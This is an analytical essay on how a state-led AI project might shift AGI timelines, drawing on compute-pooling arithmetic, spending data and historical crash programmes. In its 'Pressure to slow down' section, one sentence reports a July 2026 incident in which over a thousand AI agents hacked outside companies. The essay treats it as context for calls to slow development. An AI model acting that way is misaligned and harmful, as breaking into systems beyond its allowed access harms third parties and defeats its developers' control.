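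### China

The chance of a state mobilisation in China needs a separate estimate. The workshop leaves it out by assuming that AIR-10 first appears in the United States, and the $10 billion question combines the two countries, since it would resolve if either started a project.

The public evidence that China is pooling its compute is weak, and the mid-2026 consolidation in *AI 2027* doesn't seem to have happened. A secret project would be hard to see from outside, though. Forecasters could reasonably give Chinese pooling a wide range of start dates and keep its effect on when the first AGI arrives small while Chinese developers trail American ones.

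American announcements could make a Chinese project more likely. The Huxiu article calls Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI age and an attempt to reshape global competition in technology. If officials in Beijing see Genesis the same way, a science programme that does little for American frontier AI could still contribute to a race shock. The workshop's organisers similarly worry that confident claims about an American project might lead other countries to start their own.

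### Pressure to slow down

In the same months, AI companies also faced the strongest calls yet to slow down. These followed an incident in July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Townhall, over 1,300 employees of frontier labs then signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability, and the heads of several other companies backed him. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it paused more in September.

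Trump then invited the companies to the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord and agreed, among other things, to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. This is also coordination, but if it affects the speed of development at all, it would probably slow it slightly.

State action could slow AI much more. Townhall's columnist wants a second accord under which developers would spend at least 75% of their compute on serving users. The column cites an estimate that they now spend less than 40% on this. On that estimate, the accord would cut the share left for research and training from over 60% to at most 25%. This is only one columnist's proposal, but it shows how a president could use the same meetings and the same companies to delay AGI.

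Pressure to slow down could make a national project either less or more likely. Townhall cites a September poll in which a majority, including most Trump voters, wanted an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. That should make members of Congress reluctant to vote for a crash programme. But if the companies hold back while officials fear losing to China, the officials have a reason to pay for the work themselves. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton rejected a pause in a television interview on 30 September, arguing that America shouldn't back away while other countries go ahead.

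Companies that want to slow down might also welcome a government project. Workshop participants suggested that safety-focused companies would work with the government to get more say over the pace of development and the precautions. A forecaster should therefore split the probability of a pooled project by the project's purpose. If the chance of a pooled project is 20%, and a quarter of such projects would go slower than the companies would have gone, 15 percentage points belong with the boosts and 5 with the derailments.

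### Is a national project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner thinks some form of government project is close to inevitable. In Situational Awareness, he argues that as AI improves, scientists, executives and officials will come to agree that AGI is near, much as physicists came to agree about the bomb. He expects the government to conclude that it can't leave such a technology to a start-up.

One objection is that this argument would also apply to electricity, steel and computers. The American military depends on all three, yet those industries have stayed mostly private in the United States. The government bought the products and kept only the last few steps secret. A foreign power may know how America generates electricity and still be unable to build a stealth bomber. If AI turns out to be a general input that each user combines with its own data and tools, the military can buy it from private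 companies too.

Defenders of the analogy reply that frontier AI has choke points that electricity lacked. Training the best models takes enormous clusters that only a few companies own, and a spy who copies a finished model gets most of what the cluster produced. This is a good argument for the government to protect the labs, but a weaker one for pooling their compute, because the labs can have guards and background checks without being merged.

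The other main disagreement is about when a mobilisation would start. The first AI impressive enough to alarm a government might already be able to do AI research, in which case a state project would start after that AI already existed. Four workshop participants gave a version of this reason, and three thought the government was more likely to acquire an existing system. But several years could pass between AI that takes over many office jobs and AI that can improve itself, which would give officials time to act. A government that reacts late can still seize the leading company, but this hardly matters for a timeline forecast, because it changes who controls AGI much more than when AGI arrives.

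Money could be less of an obstacle to a state mobilisation than it seems. One participant thought the government wouldn't want to spend enough to compete with the frontier companies, but another pointed out that a consortium might need only coordination, since the companies already have the chips. The organisers also expect that a major national security shock could make Congress willing to outspend private industry.

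Much of the disagreement is over which past technologies AI resembles. The organisers collected 35 American innovations and counted how many came from government-led projects.

| Type of technology | Government-led |
|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% |
| Ambitious science and engineering goals | 63% |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% |

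A model that weights all five types equally gives a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but the group still ended at 34%. One participant's reason for going lower than the model was that such projects have become rarer since the Cold War. Another reason is that companies are already paying for AI at a scale that once required a government.

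Commentators disagree about whether the Manhattan Project comparison fits current events. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, embraces it, while Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The evidence so far suggests that a national project is possible but far from certain, and most of the action since 2024 has been limited to coordination.

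### From a probability to a start year

To use this in a forecast, a forecaster can choose one grade of mobilisation and estimate the chance that it starts in each period. The next step is to work out how much a start in that period would change the forecast.

The toy forecast gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2031 to 2040, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 is 50%. Suppose a pooled project needs two years to move people and merge clusters, and progress continues at its normal speed during that time, then runs 50% faster. If the project started in January 2030, the four years from 2032 to 2035 would bring six years' worth of normal progress. AGI that would have arrived in 2036 or 2037 would then arrive by the end of 2035, which adds 20 percentage points to the forecast for that date.

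The chances in the next table are illustrative and apply to futures where AGI would otherwise arrive after 2035.

| Start (January) | Fast years before the deadline | Points added if it happens | Chance of this start | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 | 30 | 6% | 1.8 points |
| 2030 | 4 | 20 | 8% | 1.6 points |
| 2032 | 2 | 10 | 8% | 0.8 points |
| 2034 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| Any of these | | | 30% | 4.2 points |

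The forecast rises from 50% to 54.2%. If the whole 30% chance of a national project were placed on a 2028 start, the forecast would rise to 59%, and if it were all placed on 2034, the forecast would stay at 50%. Moving the start from 2030 to 2032 reduces the rise as much as halving the project's probability would. So two forecasters who agree on the 30% can still disagree widely about the project's effect if they expect it to start in different years.

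Even 4.2 points may be too many, because the start dates in the table don't depend on when AGI would arrive. If governments wait until AGI seems close, the project starts later in the futures where AGI is far away, which are also those where an early start would have helped most. Suppose the project always starts three years before AGI would otherwise arrive. Setting up takes two years, which leaves one year of work to speed up, and the project saves four months. A 30% chance of such a project adds only one percentage point to the toy forecast.

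The Metaculus dates suggest that this is a realistic worry. In late October 2026, the site's median date for the first "weakly general" AI was September 2027, five months before its median for a Manhattan or Apollo project. Its median for the first general AI system was November 2030, about 33 months after the project's launch. A two-year set-up would leave nine of those months, and doing nine months of work 50% faster would save three months. The gap is only a rough guide because the medians come from separate questions. Excluding launch dates that have already passed would move the project's median later and shrink the gap further.

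## Converting a mobilisation into compute and years saved

A forecaster who has settled on a start year still has to estimate how much time the programme would save. One way is to compare how much computing power a government could bring together with how long the industry would take to reach that amount on its own. In July 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI did this for the United States. They estimated that a national project could carry out a training run of 2e29 FLOP (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) by the end of 2027, about two years before the industry would otherwise get there. That is about 500 times the compute xAI used for Grok 3, the largest run at the time, and nearly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4.

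Most of their arithmetic is correct. But private spending has since exceeded the amount they considered, and two years of compute growth aren't the same as two years of progress towards AGI.

### From a share of GDP to a training run

Berg and Ho imagine that the US government starts a project to pool the companies' AI resources and invest as large a share of GDP in compute as the Manhattan Project or Apollo took at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year today. NASA's budget during Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho assume money and political support because they wanted to find the physical limits, and they say they aren't predicting that a project will happen.

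The next step is to turn dollars into chips. Nvidia's H100 delivers about 2.2e10 operations per second for each dollar, which works out at roughly $45,000 a chip. Three years of Apollo-sized spending then pay for a 100-day training run of

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2e10 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2e29 FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money that goes to hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's chips 30% better value than the last. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, and the 0.4 is included because chips in a training run achieve only about 40% of their rated speed. The final 2 accounts for the chips running twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers used for the price figure. Using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would halve the result.

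They also made an estimate without using GDP, by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. This gave average hardware purchases of about $230 billion a year and a total equivalent to 27 million H100s. They estimated that a 100-day run on those chips would use 3e29 FLOP. At the 40% utilisation assumed in the first calculation, it would be about 1.9e29, which is very close to their headline figure, so the discrepancy doesn't matter.

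The $230 billion matters because it is almost the same as the Apollo figure. On Berg and Ho's own trend, American companies were already buying about as much hardware in mid-2025 as an Apollo-sized programme would.

### Is there enough power?

Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. They thought a government could manage this. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would allow the project's orders to be filled ahead of others.

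The 7.4 gigawatt figure looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, which supported about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 30 gigawatts. Chips are getting more efficient, and Berg and Ho assume a rate of 40% a year, but after two more years at that rate, 27 million would still need about 15 gigawatts, twice their figure.

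This is a serious problem for a single site. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* shows the compute of the largest data centre doubling every seven months, from 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025. If that continues, the largest site at the end of 2027 will have about 6 million, less than a quarter of what the project needs. Spreading the chips over many sites is easier, since OpenAI alone expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, but training across sites is harder to engineer.

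### The formula for years saved

Suppose compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a project multiplies it by m. After s years of ordinary growth, compute would have grown by a factor of g^s anyway. The project has therefore saved s years when g^s equals m, which gives

years saved = ln(m) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Berg and Ho say that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5 and move scaling forward by about a year. The compute that goes into the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, and ln(4.5) / ln(4) is about 1.1, so the two statements agree.

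The answer depends on the growth rate as much as on the multiplier.

| Compute multiplied by | Years saved if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

All three growth rates are realistic, but they measure different quantities. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The world's total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's compute quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A forecaster should use the growth rate of whichever quantity drives progress in their baseline.

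The same multiplier saves more time when growth is slow, because the industry would have needed longer to catch up. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the computing power of frontier training systems has grown about 3.55-fold a year since 2022, and expects that growth to slow after 2028. If growth does slow, pooling in 2030 would save more time than the same pooling today.

The formula also assumes that the multiplier applies at once and lasts. Pooling existing chips comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, but spending on new ones does not. Suppose the stock of chips triples each year, from 1 unit to 3 in the first year, and a government doubles purchases. At the end of that year the stock is 5 instead of 3, which is 1.67 times the baseline and saves about five and a half months. If purchases stay at double the baseline, the gain rises gradually towards seven and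 a half months. If the government stops paying for the extra chips, the gain shrinks again.

### Where the two years come from

We can also use the formula to check the headline claim. Grok 3 took about 4e26 FLOP to train and came out in February 2025. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a run 500 times larger, the size of the project's, would arrive four and a half years later, in the summer of 2029. The end of 2027 is about 20 months before that, which Berg and Ho round to two years. On the same trend, the largest run at the end of 2027 would be about 2e28 FLOP, so the project's run would be ten times larger.

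Pooling accounts for a factor of 4 to 5 of that. Extra money adds very little, because the trend already included Apollo-sized spending. The remaining factor of about two most likely arises because the project would use its entire cluster for one 100-day training run.

Companies don't put all their chips into one training run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. By the same formula as above, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have done a 100-day run of about 1.2e28 FLOP, roughly nine times the size that the trend gives for that date. OpenAI could therefore have made most of a tenfold jump without government help by stopping its experiments and shutting down ChatGPT. A forecaster estimating how much a state adds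 should leave out the gain from reallocating chips in this way, which cuts the saving from 20 months to about 13.

### Private spending has overtaken Apollo

The baseline has risen a lot since July 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from at least $640 billion in January's guidance to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October's. The October amount is three times the Apollo figure and six times the Manhattan Project figure. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, nearly as much as the Apollo figure for a full year.

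The comparison slightly favours the companies, because their spending is worldwide and covers things other than AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of it pays for data centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. But even after a large discount, their spending would be well above Apollo. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the same share of the $730 billion went there, and a third of that had nothing to do with AI, about $350 billion would remain.

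The supply of chips has also exceeded the estimate. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If 72% of them were in the United States and the stock has kept tripling each year, the country passed Berg and Ho's estimate of 27 million around the middle of 2026, about a year and a half before they expected a national project to need that many.

If a forecaster defines a boost as "spending on the scale of Apollo", the baseline may therefore already include it. Government money counts as a boost only if it adds to what companies spend. An extra $244 billion a year would raise the four companies' total spending by a third. With the stock of chips tripling each year, that would save about two months after one year and about three months in the long run, if the government keeps adding a third as private spending grows.

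Even three months could be optimistic, because the money saves time only if it buys additional chips. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for a tight supply. If a third more spending pushed chip prices up by 30%, it would buy only about 3% more chips. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and government money wouldn't have sped up those deliveries.

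### What pooling would add now

Pooling still seems to have the larger effect, since it doesn't need any new chips. Epoch AI's published figures for the five American developers with the most compute make a new estimate possible. Its central estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, or about 6.1 million in total.

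| What the government pools | H100 equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Years saved at 4-fold growth | At 3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All five developers | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| All AI compute in the US | 11.5 million | 6.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The last row represents 72% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that were probably in operation worldwide. It is much larger than the row above because the five leading developers had under half of the total, according to Epoch AI's estimate. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, open-weight models and much else. A government could take those chips too, but it would have to shut down much of the economy's software.

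A mobilisation would also have to deal with the companies that own the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

The multiplier depends on who would have reached AGI first without the project. The table compares the pool with OpenAI because OpenAI had the most compute. If Anthropic would have been first, the five developers' pool is 5.1 times Anthropic's compute, and the saving at fourfold growth rises from 0.9 to 1.2 years. The estimates for individual developers are also uncertain. DeepMind's, for example, has a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

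These gains will probably shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and a project can't multiply a developer's compute by much if that developer already has most of the world's supply. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. They double their share in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If they were then equal in size, merging them would only double either one's compute, saving half a year at fourfold growth.

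Companies have also begun to pool compute on their own. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site. If a government merged the two companies today, Anthropic would already be using some of xAI's chips.

### Years of compute are not years of AGI

Moving compute forward by a year brings AGI forward by a year only if progress depends on compute alone. Berg and Ho describe their two years only as an acceleration in compute scaling, and they list several reasons it might not produce anything useful.

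The clearest limit on how much time extra compute can save is that some work has to happen in sequence. Before a very large training run, developers do smaller ones to find out what breaks at the new scale. Berg and Ho suggest this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than OpenAI expected. If each tenfold increase takes six months of such tests, a 500-fold increase takes at least 16 months, however many chips the government has.

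Algorithms make an even bigger difference to the formula. If better algorithms multiply the value of a given amount of compute by a factor of a every year, and this would happen with or without the project, then

years saved = ln(m) / [ln(g) + ln(a)]

With m = 3.5 and g = 4, the pool of five developers saves 11 months if there is no algorithmic progress. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, it saves six months, because a year of ordinary progress then includes better algorithms as well as new chips, and the same chips therefore replace less of it.

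Nobody has a very precise value for *a*. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do, might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, the pool would save less than three months. The rate probably doesn't apply to the frontier, where there is no earlier model to learn from, and the author accepts that leaving out the companies' proprietary models is a weakness.

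The calculation changes again if researchers need compute to find better algorithms. More chips would then speed up algorithmic progress too, and the saving would move back towards 11 months. Whitfill and colleagues base their model on such a link. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that compute is less likely to hold research back, and that there is a good chance AI could keep speeding up its own software without additional hardware. If so, a government that pools chips late in the process would gain less from them than the formula suggests.

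Researchers are scarce too. Pooling would give each project several times as many chips, but not several times as many people who can design a good experiment, and the earlier estimates of clearances and reorganisation suggest that the pool could lose some of these people. On the other hand, merging the companies would let their staff share methods they now keep secret from each other, which could help from the first week.

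Data could be another limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the data available by 2030 would support training runs of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. A 2e29 FLOP run in 2027 is above the low end of that range, and less data would be available then than in 2030.

New chips also take time to arrive. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the wait between planning a project and deploying the resulting model, and finds that it gets longer as the investment grows.

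| What the developer needs | Rough investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

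A state programme that starts in 2028 and depends on new factories would therefore not affect AGI dates before 2032 or 2033. It could still help earlier by shortening delays such as the time it takes to build data centres. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while a data centre of that size normally takes one to two years, and Epoch AI mentions an AI Manhattan Project as one way to build more data centres that quickly.

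Berg and Ho acknowledge that their estimate might not hold if there were a war over Taiwan, because Nvidia would be less likely to be able to supply all the hardware.

Pooling the five developers' chips saves 11 months on compute, which falls to six months once algorithms count for a share of progress. If work stops for three months while the companies merge, the saving drops to about three months. If work doesn't stop and algorithms speed up along with the chips, the saving could be a year or slightly more. For a project that mainly pools existing chips, three months to a year is easier to defend than the two years in the headline, and the project could still save nothing.

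### Who is paying for the trend?

Before adding any of these savings to a forecast, a forecaster has to make sure that the baseline doesn't already include them. In most cases, it is enough to check how much the baseline assumes the world will spend on compute and who it assumes will pay.

| What the baseline assumes | Who would pay without a government programme | How to treat the government's money |
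|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps growing at the current rate | Companies and investors | A boost only if it buys chips beyond the trend |
| Compute keeps growing at the current rate | Nobody could afford to | Already in the baseline; the chance that it doesn't come belongs with the derailments |
| Growth slows because private money runs out | Companies, but less each year | A boost, as large as the gap it fills |
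| Growth slows because factories and power can't keep up | Companies, with money to spare | A boost only if it shortens the waits |

For example, suppose a baseline has compute growing fourfold a year until the end of 2027 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, because investors become more cautious. If a government programme keeps growth at fourfold for two more years, compute at the end of 2029 is (4 / 2.5)², or 2.56, times the baseline. That extra growth would take about a year at the slower rate. If another forecaster's baseline already has fourfold growth throughout, the same programme adds no compute to that forecast.

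Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, which estimates when transformative AI will arrive, has a separate component for projected investment, so a reader can see and change the spending assumption. A forecast that extends a trend in benchmark scores also depends on an assumption about spending, but the reader has to ask the forecaster what it is.

Private investors look able to fund AI compute for the next year or two. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders mostly relied on Google and Broadcom to cover part of the losses if payments stopped, but they lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest without that protection. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

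But there are signs of strain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital investments in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Partly because of this spending, Nasdaq 100 companies lost over $1 trillion in market value in a single day at the end of October.

Fourfold growth becomes much harder to fund further ahead. At the moment, leading developers can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they can no longer increase their share, fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $4 trillion in 2029, equal to about 13% of today's American GDP, or sixteen times the share that Apollo took at its peak. Epoch AI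 thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. A forecaster who extends fourfold growth that far has already assumed a mobilisation larger than any government project discussed here, and shouldn't add a national project's spending on top.

Pooling needs a separate check because it changes who uses the chips rather than who pays for them. If the baseline tracks the leading developer's compute, pooling can raise that compute and belongs on the list of boosts. If the baseline tracks the world's total compute, a merger of five companies leaves the total unchanged, and the forecaster has to add the effect of pooling separately. If the baseline assumes that one company will take over most of the world's AI compute by 2030, it already includes much of the effect of a national project.

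## What past wars and crash programmes did to technology dates

If pooling AI chips today would save a year at most, that would be modest by the standards of the crash programmes people usually compare it with. A forecaster who assumes a national project would save five years can check how often past programmes saved that much, and under what conditions.

### Measuring the years saved

Nobody can observe when someone would have reached the same goal without the programme. A forecaster has to estimate that date from forecasts made before the programme began, from how long other countries took, or from the usual pace in the field.

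| Programme | Start | Goal | Result | Expected beforehand | Rough saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | October 1941 | Atomic bomb | July 1945 | End of 1943 (British scientists) | Perhaps 5–10 years |
| Wartime penicillin | July 1941 | Mass production | Mid-1944 | No clear date | Perhaps a few years |
| Apollo | May 1961 | People on the Moon by 1970 | July 1969 | After 1970 (NASA's 1959 plan) | A year, possibly decades |
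| Operation Warp Speed | May 2020 | Vaccine, with 300 million doses by January 2021 | Authorised December 2020, too few doses | During 2021 or later | Months |
| War on Cancer | December 1971 | Conquer cancer | Not reached | 1976 (campaigners) | None towards a cure by then |
| Fifth Generation | 1982 | Computers that reason, within ten years | Ended without them | Early 1990s | None visible |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983 | Machine intelligence for the military | Ended in 1993 without it | About ten years | None visible |

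The last column is mostly judgment. In the summer of 1941 a British committee thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The Manhattan Project missed that date by a year and a half, but since the estimate already assumed a crash programme, the delay shows only that the programme was slower than its supporters hoped (another example of the planning fallacy).

To estimate how much the wartime programme sped up the bomb, we need to know when one would have arrived without it. German officials thought in 1942 that they would need three to four years, which they decided was too late to affect the war. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with a lot of help from spies inside the American project. In peacetime, an American president would have struggled to justify the cost, so a first bomb in the mid-1950s is plausible. That would mean the programme brought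 the bomb forward by about a decade, but this is a guess based more on politics than on physics.

It is even less certain how much Apollo sped up the first Moon landing. Before Kennedy's decision, NASA planned to land people on the Moon some time after 1970, which suggests that Apollo brought the landing forward by at least a year or so. But nobody has landed there since 1972, so without the race the first landing might have come decades later.

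Penicillin had been known since 1928, and a team in Oxford had treated its first patients with it by 1941. The American programme had to find a way to make it in bulk, and production rose about eightyfold between 1943 and 1944. Chemists also tried to synthesise the drug but didn't succeed until 1957, so the wartime supply came from growing the mould in tanks.

### What forecasters expected in 2020

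COVID-19 vaccines are a better test because many people published dated forecasts during their development. China published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, according to *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials*, and the US FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine eleven months later, on 11 December. A vaccine normally takes 5 to 10 years to reach the market, according to *Development and implementation of a potential coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) vaccine*. Even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five years, according to *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine*.

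The vaccine therefore came four to nine years earlier than it would have at the usual pace, but only months earlier than informed people expected in 2020.

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Event | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Good Judgment | Widely available before April 2021 | 9% | Nearly 100 million Americans had a first dose by then |
| Late June | 28 vaccine experts | A trial with at least 5,000 people reports | March 2021 | November 2020 |
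| Late June | 28 vaccine experts | Available to people at highest risk | March/April 2021 | December 2020 |
| Late June | 28 vaccine experts | Available to the general public | September/October 2021 | April 2021 in the US |
| June | Experts and Metaculus forecasters | Approval in the US or EU | May 2021 | December 2020 |
| July | Experts and Metaculus forecasters | Approval in the US or EU | April 2021 | December 2020 |
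| August | Experts and Metaculus forecasters | US emergency authorisation | February 2021 | December 2020 |
| September | Experts and Metaculus forecasters | US emergency authorisation | January 2021 | December 2020 |

The first row comes from Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020), and the expert survey comes from Kish (2020), *McGill-CMU Study*. The experts also gave the earliest date they thought possible for each event. For people at highest risk, the average earliest date was February 2021, still two months later than the actual date.

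The last four rows come from *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, by McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu. They asked specialists in vaccines and infectious disease, and forecasters from the top 1% on Metaculus, for full probability distributions, then averaged these with equal weights. At the end of June 2020 the group expected an approval in about ten or eleven months, but it came in five and a half. The approval in December 2020 fell inside the group's 80% interval (November 2020 to August 2022), but close to its early end. The group was further off about the rollout, giving only a 10% chance that more than 100,000 people would have received an approved vaccine by the end of 2020. Over two million Americans had received one by then.

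Some people were more optimistic. A writer for UnHerd recalls telling friends in May that emergency authorisation would most likely come by the end of the year, and says a McKinsey report in July gave the same forecast. But a forecaster who spoke to Time expected mid-2021 and thought the timeline given by Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, was unrealistic. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, a survey from the same year, 23% of doctors thought there would never be a useful vaccine.

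*Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the expert survey asked for the probability of two setbacks, a serious safety warning on the first widely used vaccine and a first large trial that failed to show the vaccine worked. The survey didn't ask about anything that might speed the work up. The experts gave the failed trial a 40% chance, while members of the public in the United States and Canada gave it 55%. Yet the public's median dates for a generally available vaccine were, if anything, slightly earlier than the experts'. So people who expect more setbacks don't necessarily give later dates, at least when nobody makes them combine the two estimates.

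We can't use these forecasts to measure how much time Operation Warp Speed saved, because the forecasters in the table made their estimates after the American government announced the programme on 15 May 2020 and could already take it into account. On 12 May, Fauci said he was cautiously optimistic about having an effective vaccine within one or two years, according to the list of events in *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out*. Authorisation came 5 to 17 months earlier than that, but not all of the difference is due to Warp Speed. Pfizer paid for its own development work and took only an advance order from the programme. Moderna, which relied much more on American government money, was authorised a week later.

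The much larger saving of four to nine years came from the whole emergency response, including companies, regulators and other governments. It also required vaccine technology that researchers had spent years developing before the pandemic. A forecaster who uses that saving as the expected effect of one government programme overestimates the programme.

### Programmes that missed

Japan's Fifth Generation project set out in 1982 to build computers that could reason and understand language. It relied on one style of programming and on specialised hardware to run it. The project produced working parallel computers, but ordinary machines improved quickly and hardly anyone adopted the Japanese design. Fear of the project helped to launch DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help manage battles. The vehicle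 could follow roads slowly in good conditions, but the programme ended without anything like the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for.

President Nixon began the War on Cancer in January 1971 by calling for the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and put people on the Moon. Campaigners had hoped to conquer cancer by 1976, the country's bicentennial. Age-adjusted cancer death rates in the US kept rising until 1991 and have since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The research money probably brought some treatments forward, so the programme fell short of its goal but was not a complete waste.

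Nixon's comparison suffers from selection bias. If people remember crash programmes mainly because they succeeded, those examples will make the next one look too promising. Levin and Maas list the Manhattan Project, Apollo and three large science projects as the most comparable precedents for AGI, and all five succeeded. They mention Strategic Computing only in a footnote, where they concede that governments could attempt ten sprints and find that nine were premature. If the tenth saved five years and the others saved nothing, the average saving would be six months.

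The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) goes further in arguing from success. It cites the vaccines and expresses certainty that a similar programme could produce AIR-10, the AI research system from the IAPS workshop, within a year, but one success can't justify that much confidence.

Adding three famous failures helps, but it doesn't give a success rate of four in seven, because the seven cases aren't a random sample. A fair count would select programmes by their size and what their founders promised, without looking at the results. It would include every programme that qualified, even failures that hardly anyone remembers.

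### Did the Second World War speed up technology?

A war can bring one technology forward while slowing the rest of the economy. Economists disagree about which effect was larger in the United States during the Second World War, and the two main sides measure different things.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, study the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid for much of America's wartime research, including work on radar and penicillin. Using data on all the inventions it funded, they compare later patenting in the places and technologies that got a lot of its money with those that got less. They find that the funding helped create clusters of inventors and high-tech companies, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They think this happened largely because innovative people and businesses attract more of the same. However, the office gave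 contracts to institutions that were already strong, so those places might have pulled ahead anyway.

The economic historian Alexander Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that the war was a detour for American manufacturing. He measures total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth left over after subtracting the growth of labour and capital. He compares 1941 with 1948 because prices and output during the war are hard to interpret, and because only about 5% of American defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had happened by December 1941. Using the figures for output, capital and labour from his earlier paper, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), the annual calculation is

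TFP growth = 1.98% − 0.3 × 3.90% − 0.7 × 1.94% ≈ −0.55%

Field now puts the decline at 1.40% a year, compared with growth of 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. Almost all of the revision comes from adding government-owned factories to the capital estimate, which raises capital growth from 3.90% to 6.75%. With that figure, the formula gives −1.40%.

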